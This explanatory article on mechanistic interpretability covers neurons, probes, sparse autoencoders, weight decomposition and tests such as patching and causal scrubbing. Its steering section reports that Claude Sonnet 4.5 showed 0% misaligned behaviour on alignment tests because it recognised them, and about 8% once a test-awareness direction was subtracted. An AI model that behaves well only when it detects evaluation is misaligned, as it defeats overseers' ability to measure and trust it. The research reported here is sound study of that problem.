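# Which learned neural network features can be completely explained, and why few have been

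## Neurons, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Programmers choose the form of the function, and a training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Some networks recognise objects in photographs, and far larger ones generate chatbot replies.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a trained network's weights how it arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares this to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, where researchers take the object apart, propose what each part does and test the proposal. Much of the work is on features, which are internal quantities that track some property of the input, such as a curve in an image,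 and that later steps of the computation use. Researchers have named a great many features, but there are very few for which anyone can state exactly when the feature is active, how the weights produce it and what it does afterwards.

### One neuron by hand

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one more constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice for that function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is

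ReLU(w·x + b), with ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias, and w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that input, and the neuron is active when the number is above zero.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, the brightness of one pixel and of the pixel to its right, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its weights are 1 and −1, and its bias is 0.

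| Left pixel | Right pixel | w·x + b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is active only where a light pixel has a darker one on its right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. We could have worked this out from the weights alone. Because they are equal and opposite, the weighted sum is the difference in brightness between the two pixels. Even brightness gives zero, and ReLU sets negative differences to zero. The bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −0.2, the neuron responds only to differences above 0.2, so a pixel of brightness 0.6 beside one of 0.5 gives −0.1 before ReLU and an activation of zero.

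Training can find nearly the same weights without anyone choosing them. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, starts with two random weights, an image of 6 by 8 pixels, and the edge map that the weights 1 and −1 would give. Its program then adjusts both weights ten times, each time in the direction that reduces the squared error. One run ended at 1.04 and −0.93.

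Only someone who knows what the detector is for will recognise its two learned weights as a slightly imperfect difference, rather than two unlabelled decimals. The description "left minus right" is also slightly wrong, because the learned weights give 0.11 instead of 0 on a plain white patch. For brightnesses between 0 and 1, the error is never larger than 0.11. An accurate description of even this detector therefore needs a rule, the range of inputs it covers and the largest error within that range.

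### From layers to image networks

Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their activations together become the input of the next layer. ReLU makes stacking layers useful. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without ReLU or a similar function between them, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can.

Suppose the edge detector is joined by a second neuron with weights −1 and 1, which is active when the right pixel is lighter. A neuron in the next layer that adds the two activations, with weights 1 and 1, is then active at either kind of edge and zero on even patches. On black and white pixels, this computes "one or the other but not both", which no single ReLU neuron can do. The circuit has three neurons and six weights, and a reader can follow every step on paper.

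A photograph has far more than two pixels, and an edge may lie anywhere in it. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* calculates that a layer connecting every pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 image to every point of an equally large output would need a trillion weights. If the layer applies the same weights at every position, it needs about four million. If each output also depends only on a small neighbourhood, the number falls to a few hundred at most, and a 3 by 3 pixel window needs nine. Sliding one small set of weights across the image in this way is called convolution.

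Each set of weights produces a map of where its pattern occurs, called a channel or feature map, and a layer computes many of these maps in parallel. Researchers who study image networks usually treat a channel as one neuron, because the same weights produce every value in it. By that count, InceptionV1, an image classifier that is a standard subject of this research, has around 10,000 neurons. According to the online journal Distill, that is few enough for a group of people to examine one by one. Neurons in deeper layers depend on wider patches of the image, because each of their inputs already summarises a patch, and they can respond to larger and more abstract patterns.

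### Transformers

Language models have a different design, the transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer takes its input from the current vector at each token and adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

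Two sorts of layer alternate along the stream. An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons like the one computed above, although many transformers use a smoother curve in place of ReLU. It treats each token's vector separately. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each contains several attention heads that work independently of one another. For the token at position i, a head adds to the residual stream the vector

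Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and the sum runs over that token and the ones before it. The number Aᵢⱼ states how much of the material comes from position j. The head computes it by comparing the vectors at the two positions and scaling the results so that they add up to one. The matrices W_V and W_O, both learned, determine what the head extracts there and in what form it adds it at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two matters are separable: where a head takes information from is one question, and what it copies is another. Researchers can therefore study them apart.

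The additive design also lets one trace any vector in the residual stream back to the separate contributions that make it up. But it creates two difficulties. First, the individual numbers in the stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Second, many neurons share few dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. They studied only models with at most two layers and removed the MLP layers, because they had had much less success in understanding those.

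### Why training leaves no description

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers who train a network can record every weight, activation and training step, which is more than most sciences can do with their objects. They attribute the difficulty of explaining networks to complexity.

The training procedure computes, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it. The procedure does not specify features such as edges, curves or grammar. A group of weights that computes something useful survives because it lowers the error, but training leaves no record of what the group computes, such as the variable names and comments a programmer would write. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company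 designs the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the same of the strategies that its Claude models learn, which the developers cannot read.

One also cannot safely guess the mechanism from the task. Sharkey and colleagues note that image models rely on texture more than people do, even recognising elephants by their hide instead of their shape. Some learned features had no name before researchers found them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons in image models that are active where fine detail on one side meets smooth, blurry texture on the other. Hardly anyone would have thought to look for such a detector, but its use is clear in hindsight, because a sharp object in front of an out-of-focus background produces that pattern along its outline.

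### Three claims from 2020

In March 2020, a group at OpenAI proposed studying neural networks from the bottom up, one neuron and one weight at a time. Their essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is based on three claims that they labelled speculative. They modelled this format on the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two were right, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The group thought a strong claim was worth making even if it turned out to be false.

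Their first claim is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, if a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two edge detectors above, a₁ + a₂ measures an edge of either kind, and a₁ − a₂ recovers the signed difference in brightness. A single neuron such as a₁ is also a direction, and Olah and colleagues found that single neurons were often the most helpful directions to look at in InceptionV1.

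They based the claim on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, and they acknowledged that colleagues were divided over it. They also reported exceptions, including a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attributed these exceptions to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers still disagree about which unit to analyze. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the features researchers extract with a transcoder, a sparse stand-in for an MLP layer, are really single neurons.

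The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a set of the network's features together with the weights between them. One of the essay's examples spans four layers of InceptionV1 and recognises dogs' heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights at each stage, and at the end, neurons that take positive input from both respond to a head facing either way. The three-neuron edge detector also handles two cases separately and then joins them.

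The weights also encode position, so a neuron for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side. The researchers had expected a cruder detector that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some parts of the head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways, which the essay mentions but does not analyse. Such an account is more than a story because it can be refuted. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights.

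The third claim, universality, holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four families of image network, and had seen a few low-level features recur in networks trained on images of places instead of objects. They also warned that a high correlation between neurons in two networks does not prove that they compute the same thing, since a detector for fur and a detector for the body of a dog will be active on much the same photographs.

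Later tests support a weaker version of the claim. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the object similarities represented in each of 162 image models into 50 dimensions. They then scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Human raters could not interpret 78% of the dimensions in the least universal group, compared with 4% in the most universal group.

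That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to catalogue features once and reuse the catalogue. But the dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to its overall pattern of similarities as the shared dimensions did, so the part that is hard to interpret is substantial. The study also compared patterns of similarity rather than weights, so it did not test whether circuits are universal.

The evidence from language models is more limited. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) cites earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found neurons with consistent meanings in separately trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It also cites older studies in which few neurons matched directly between networks. Simon and colleagues add that how much networks seem to converge depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

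Universality matters less than the other two claims to whether a feature can be completely explained. If it were false, an explanation of a curve detector in InceptionV1 would still be true of that model, but researchers would have to start again with each new one.

### One feature, one behaviour, a whole network

Researchers can understand a feature without understanding the network that contains it. For example, the formula for the two-pixel edge detector determines whether the detector is active on any possible input, regardless of the layers above it, but is not enough to predict whether the network will classify a photograph as a beagle or a bus.

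A behaviour is a regularity in what the network does with a certain kind of input, and it lies between a single feature and the whole network in scale. A clear example comes from a small language model that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code while forcing most of its weights to be zero. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for closing strings correctly uses two MLP neurons, five channels of the residual stream and a small part of one attention layer. The neurons produce one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. The attention operation then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the string ends. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they instead deleted the circuit's few connections.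 They describe large parts of the same model's computation as uninterpreted.

Understanding a whole network would take much more. Sharkey and colleagues say that knowing a network's mechanisms should let us predict what it does even on arbitrary inputs, or serve some other practical purpose. Olah and colleagues thought it was very hard to make, or even formulate, robustly true statements about an entire network, so they turned to small circuits, where statements can be evaluated by mathematical reasoning. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about its circuits.

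## What counts as a feature and how features are found

Researchers agree more easily on examples of features than on a definition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to some of the possible inputs, and calls the feature active on those inputs. The definition does not require that the network use the numbers, so nearly anything qualifies, including the number of vowels in a sentence. Researchers have looked for features in single neurons, in directions, in the entries of a learned dictionary, in curved arrangements of activations, and in pieces of the weights themselves.

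### Single neurons

The advantage of a neuron is that the network already defines it exactly. A researcher still has to find a description of it. The usual method is to run the network on a large collection of images or texts, sort them by the neuron's activation, and look for something the top few dozen have in common.

Top examples can mislead because they show only the strongest activations. A neuron whose strongest responses are all to dogs may respond at half strength to fur coats. Researchers therefore also make inputs, called synthetic stimuli, that vary one property and keep the rest fixed. For the two-pixel edge detector, they could vary the brightness of each pixel in steps from 0 to 1 and compare the activations with the proposed rule.

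Nobody can do this by hand for every unit of a language model. In automated labelling, a second language model reads passages on which a unit is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. In the simpler intruder test, a model sees four passages on which the unit is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Both scores depend only on when the unit is active, not on the weights that make it active or its effect on the rest of the network.

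A catalogue of neurons misses any quantity that the network spreads over several neurons. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) concede that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but they object that it is needlessly long and that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In 2026, researchers reopened the dispute over how far this objection holds for language models.

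### Directions and linear probes

A direction can capture a quantity that many neurons share. The standard tool for finding one is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents the sentiment of film reviews. She labels each review y = 1 for favourable or y = 0 for unfavourable, records the layer's activation vector h on each, and finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average of

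(w·h + b − y)².

If the probe also predicts the labels of reviews outside the training set, sentiment can be read along the direction w. Another method, difference in means, takes less computation. It subtracts the average activation on unfavourable reviews from the average on favourable ones and uses the result as the direction.

A probe finds only what someone thought to label, and it may find information that the network never uses. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested for the second problem in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They trained probes to read the sum from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, while it added two numbers. Then they overwrote the activations along the probes' directions to encode a different sum. The model's answers shifted towards the new sum, even on questions about months and weekdays, so it does use those directions.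 But the researchers had to write in the new values at ten times their natural size, which suggests that the directions are not the only thing controlling the answer.

### Learned dictionaries

A layer of two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions. It can still hold three features, at angles of 120 degrees to one another, if they are rarely active together. This is superposition, and a sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo it without labels. It takes an activation vector x of d numbers and computes

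f = ReLU(Ex), x̂ = Df.

The encoder E has m rows and the decoder D has m columns, with m much larger than d. Each column of D is a direction, one entry in the dictionary, and f gives the amount of each entry present in x. Training adjusts E and D over millions of recorded activations to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active entries and λ is the price of each. A count gives training no slope to follow, so in practice researchers substitute a smoother penalty, such as the sum of the activations, or keep only the k largest.

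Suppose the three directions at 120 degrees are both the rows of E and the columns of D. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the decoder reconstructs A exactly. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction has the right direction but half the correct length. The method depends on features rarely occurring together, and whatever it fails to reconstruct remains unexplained.

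*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses public dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B with more than 30,000 entries for each of the model's 32 layers. Anthropic's largest dictionary in 2024 had about 34 million entries, and the team that built it thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger.

One entry in layer 18 behaved as its automatic label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", suggests. Its activation rose as the test sentences moved from quantum physics to a macchiato to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and it was also active on German and Japanese passages about coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. An entry in layer 29 had a similar label, "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed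 this entry, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

The label may be the only thing wrong here. "Active on the token 'coff'" is a more precise rule than any about coffee, and a few well-chosen sentences were enough to show that the label was wrong. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they cannot say how common such mistakes are.

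### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Better labels do not help when the entry itself is a product of how someone trained the dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied entries that track the first letter of a word. They looked for feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary becomes two or more narrower entries in a larger one. They detected it by training probes that could use only k entries and looking for a jump in accuracy when k rose by one. Going from one entry to two barely changed the score for the letter N but improved it markedly for L, which means that the dictionary had divided "begins with L" between two entries.

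Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that the activation on the word "short" is s + t, where s is the direction for words that begin with S and t is the direction for that particular word. A dictionary with separate entries for s and t needs both to be active to reconstruct it. If training instead changes the entry for the word from t to s + t, that entry alone reconstructs the activation just as well, and the penalty is lower. The entry for S then no longer activates on "short", although the network still represents the first letter. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, so making a dictionary bigger does not fix the problem.

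A dictionary's entries depend partly on chance. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting values, and only about 30% of the entries were shared. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a list of the features the model truly uses. Some entries may differ because the model has far more features than any dictionary can hold, so different runs yield different samples. But researchers have also extracted plausible-looking entries from networks with random weights, so a readable entry is weak evidence that the network learned anything corresponding to it.

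### Dictionaries against simpler methods

Two results in early 2025 changed many researchers' view of sparse autoencoders. Wu, Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well a method detects a given concept in text and steers a model towards it. They tested methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. On detection, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, difference in means scored 0.94 on average and sparse autoencoders 0.70. On steering, where the maximum is 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 and sparse autoencoders 0.17.

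In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A probe that used only one dictionary entry could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of request. Training the dictionaries on chat data closed about half of this gap. The team announced that it would give this line of work lower priority.

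AxBench's detection result is partly due to the automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose the entry, the score rose to about 0.9. On steering, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued later in 2025 that people had picked the wrong entries, because an entry can be active on a concept without promoting it in the output. When they kept only entries with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods trained with labels. Other defenders of dictionaries pointed out that both tests supply the concept in advance, whereas dictionaries are meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

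The last reply is a good defence of dictionaries as a tool for exploration, but it gives less support to the claim that their entries are the network's own variables. If the model had a single variable for harmful intent and the dictionary had isolated it, a probe on that entry alone should have worked.

### The weekday circle

Some quantities do not fit on a line at all. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation divides it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place might count as two independent features, and the breed of a dog as many features of which only one is active at a time. To find features that resist both divisions, they grouped dictionary entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group alone, and plotted the result. In GPT-2, the group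 for days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. If α numbers the days from 0 to 6, each day lies near the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

A single direction is not enough here. Along the horizontal axis, for example, days 1 and 6 have the same value.

They then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as what day is two days from Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the point for one day to the position of another and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

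Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does the calculation by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of its activation from such questions into plain addition problems, the model usually wrote the sum from the month question, even though no month question contains that number. The answer appears at the end of the prompt by layer 18, but the circle for the answer appears there only in layers 22 to 25. The model seems to use the circle to store which month or day it is dealing with, and to do the addition elsewhere.

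"Circle" may be too strong a word for how the model represents the days of the week. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" move slightly towards Sunday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test with clock times in *Spokes, not a Ring*. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same strength in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the days either.

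They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. Days are a discrete concept, so the result may not carry over to continuous ones such as colour. For weekdays, though, seven dictionary entries might describe the states quite well. They would omit the order of the days, because nothing in a list of seven entries places Monday next to Tuesday.

### Components of the weights

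All the units so far except the neuron are patterns in activations, and as Goodfire, an interpretability company, puts it in explaining its own approach, reading activations does not immediately explain the computation that produced them. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each piece reads its input along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. There are endlessly many ways to do this, so the method needs further conditions.

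Attribution-based parameter decomposition, proposed by Braun and colleagues, splits a network's weights into components that must meet three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The algorithm uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top k, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original network's. It recovered the known mechanisms of several tiny networks, but each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right k.

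Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both obstacles. They used the small pieces u_c v_cᵀ and trained a function to give each one a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for the input at hand. They then multiplied each piece by

g + (1 − g)r,

with r drawn at random between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, and one with g = 0 may end up anywhere between full strength and nothing. Training penalises any change in the output and any importance above zero, so a piece can count as unimportant only if the network does not care how much of it remains.

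A 2026 successor replaces some of the random draws with ones that an optimiser chooses to do the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the nearly 39,000 available pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. In the attention layer that the paper examined most closely, no query or key piece sat entirely within one attention head, so treating each head as a unit would have split these pieces.

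The method also resists feature splitting. If it divided one mechanism into many narrow pieces and marked only one as important, the others would sometimes switch on too and spoil the output. When the researchers raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all their entries.

But the decomposition is far from exact. With only the important pieces switched on, the model performed no better than the original had after about 12% of its training. Given enough steps, the optimiser could also ruin the output, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance would not be desirable. And because g comes from a separate trained network, the rule for when a piece matters is itself unexplained. The pieces must also be grouped into mechanisms. In *Functioning coactivation,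 not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner joined pieces that matter on the same inputs and recovered the groups almost perfectly for small networks whose mechanisms are known.

The announcement of the 2026 method, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Tests on larger models are less encouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models. On the intruder test, the pieces scored 37% in GPT-2, but only 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B, about what guessing gives. The paper's own method, which ties each piece of the weights to an activation feature, scored 62% and 57% on the two larger models. It doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights, or the unimportant ones to be removable in any combination.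 Dropping these conditions makes the pieces easier to interpret, but the conditions are what made decomposing the weights attractive for a complete explanation.

### What the choice of unit decides

An explanation can be exact only if the quantity it explains has an exact definition. The network itself defines a neuron's activation, and it also defines the projection onto a direction once that direction is chosen. A dictionary entry's activation depends on the encoder E, which is not part of the network, though one can still trace which weights raise or lower it. The later layers receive x rather than its reconstruction, so an explanation of how the entries affect those layers has to include the remainder or measure the error from omitting it. Splitting the weights into pieces avoids this remainder only if the pieces add up to the original matrix.

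The unit also determines whether a short rule exists. The "coff" entry probably has one, and a researcher only needs to replace the label. For an entry that tracks words beginning with S except those that other entries have absorbed, an exact rule has to list the exceptions, and the list may change whenever someone retrains the dictionary. More testing would make the list more accurate but no shorter. A neuron, by contrast, has an exact and permanent formula, but if it contributes a little to hundreds of unrelated quantities, there may be no short rule for when it is active.

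## What a complete explanation must contain

An explanation of a neuron has to be much shorter than the computation it describes, and it has to use terms that people understand, such as brightness or days of the week. A list of the neuron's weights is therefore not an explanation, even though it is enough to calculate the neuron's activation on every possible input. Shortening usually loses some accuracy, so a complete explanation also states how much is lost. It has five parts, and the two-pixel edge detector with the learned weights 1.04 and −0.93 is simple enough that its explanation has all five.

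| Part | The two-pixel edge detector |
|---|---|
| When the feature is active | When the left pixel is brighter than the right one, in proportion to the difference |
| How the weights compute it | Two nearly equal and opposite weights subtract one brightness from the other, and ReLU sets negative results to zero |
| What it does downstream | A neuron in the next layer adds it to the mirror-image detector, and so responds to edges of either kind |
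| Range of inputs | Brightnesses from 0 to 1 |
| Error | At most 0.11 |

An explanation needs the last two rows, the range and the error, though they are easy to leave out. A single odd input refutes almost any rule that has no stated range, and if the error isn't stated, nobody can tell whether an exception comes from rounding or shows that the rule is wrong. For a language model, the range is normally a collection of texts, and the error is an average over that collection because a maximum over all possible texts is usually infeasible to compute.

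### Labels, locations and steering

A label describes only when a feature is active, and often does so inaccurately. For example, "references to coffee" was the wrong label for a dictionary entry that is active on the token "coff". Even a correct label would leave out which weights make the entry active and what the model uses it for.

A complete explanation must do more than find where a behaviour happens. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to a model's activations until the model can no longer answer a question, then restore the activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the answer back. This shows where the necessary information passes through the network, but not how the weights put it there or what form it takes.

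Steering can succeed with even less knowledge. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

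This result was useful, and getting it didn't require knowing how the weights compute the direction or which later layers use it. The result also doesn't establish what the direction represents. Nanda and colleagues note that it might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, which would raise the rate on their own, though they doubt it does. They classify the work as control rather than understanding.

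### Prediction, ablation and patching

The most lenient test of an explanation is whether someone can use it to predict activations, as in automated labelling. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) favours a harder test, in which researchers replace the network's real activations with the predicted ones and check whether it performs as well as before. An explanation that misses rare but important cases can score well on the first test and still fail the second.

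Ablation tests whether the network uses a part. Researchers remove the part and measure the change in performance, but they have to choose what to put in its place. Setting its output to zero can do damage unrelated to the information it carries, because later layers may depend on its usual output much as they depend on a bias. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeros and used averages instead. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They replaced each part they removed with its mean activation over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name belongs in that position but erased which name it should be.

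Replacing a module's output with its average can also mislead. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes an imaginary network with a main module and a backup that takes over when the main module's output is zero. If the main module's average output is also zero, replacing its output with the average will switch on the backup, and the main module will look useless. The appendix therefore recommends resampling, which replaces the module's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. This activation really occurs in the network but has no connection to the current input.

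Activation patching uses a chosen input instead of a random one. To find out whether an attention head carries the name "Mary", a researcher can replace its output with its output on a sentence about other people and measure how far the model's tendency to predict "Mary" falls. Wang and colleagues developed a narrower form, path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to selected later parts of the model. They used it to work backwards from the answer, finding at each step which earlier heads mattered to the ones already found.

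### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Patching finds parts one at a time, but a circuit is a claim about all of them together. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for it. Let F(M) be the average score of the whole model M on a task, and F(C) the score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task as well as the model, so F(C) is close to F(M).
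- Completeness: the circuit contains every part that the model uses. If so, removing any set K of the circuit's parts should do the same harm in both cases, and F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: the circuit has no irrelevant parts. Each one affects the score, at least once certain others are gone.

The second criterion exists because GPT-2 has unexpected backup heads, which start copying the correct name to the output only when researchers ablate the heads that normally copy it. A circuit without the backups can be faithful, because the model normally works without them. But if researchers remove the main copying heads from both the circuit and the whole model, the model recovers and the circuit does not. The final circuit of 26 heads included the backups and did much better than a naive circuit in these comparisons, but it still failed the hardest of them.

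Completeness in this sense means only that the list of parts has no gaps. This is much narrower than a complete explanation, because the list could be perfect without anyone knowing what any part computes. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers in place throughout. The model could still do the task when any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all of those later layers were removed together, so they contribute something that the circuit does not describe.

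### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research wanted to test what each part of a network computes as well as which parts matter. Their method, described in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), treats an explanation as a list of differences that should not affect the network's behavior, then introduces them all at once.

In one example, a network receives three numbers and has to predict a true-or-false label. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D checks whether at least one of those two is, and part C is irrelevant. If this is right, A's activations on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be equivalent, because the first number is above 3 in both. Researchers running the network on (5, 6, 7) may therefore swap in A's activation from (8, 0, 4). They may not do the same for B, because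 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. For C, they may use an activation from any input.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each part, it picks a random input that agrees with the current one on whatever the part supposedly computes, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. The network then runs on activations from many inputs that share only what matters under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis has missed something the network relies on, performance averaged over many repetitions should drop.

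The test cannot check a property that only one input in the data has, because there is no other such input to swap in. Chan and colleagues also warn that a false hypothesis can sometimes pass. A lookup table that lists every input with its output would pass perfectly, because the test measures whether an account is faithful, not whether it is short.

### What 80% of the loss means

Researchers usually report the outcome as a percentage of the loss recovered. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose that the full model has a loss of 3.0, that it rises to 5.0 when researchers remove the part in question, and that it is 3.4 when the explanation takes the part's place. Then

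loss recovered = (5.0 − 3.4) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 80%.

This percentage depends heavily on the baseline loss of 5.0. If researchers instead set the model's whole residual stream to zero to get the baseline, that loss might be 13, and the same explanation would recover (13 − 3.4) / (13 − 3.0) = 96%. Causal scrubbing uses another baseline, the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs, and the appendix describes the percentage as useful for comparing losses but not very meaningful as a fraction.

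Even with a fair baseline, the percentage treats every step in loss as equally valuable. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objects that the last few tenths are by far the hardest for a language model to gain, and proposes asking how much training compute a model would need to reach the degraded loss. Suppose that loss falls with compute C as

L = 1.7 + aC^(−0.15),

which is close to the curve that DeepMind fitted in its Chinchilla study of 2022. Going from 3.4 to 3.0 then takes (1.7 / 1.3)^(1/0.15), or about six times the compute. So the explanation that recovered 80% of the loss has reduced the model to one trained with a sixth of the compute. For a better model, the same gap is far worse: going from 2.4 to 2.0 takes nearly 300 times the compute.

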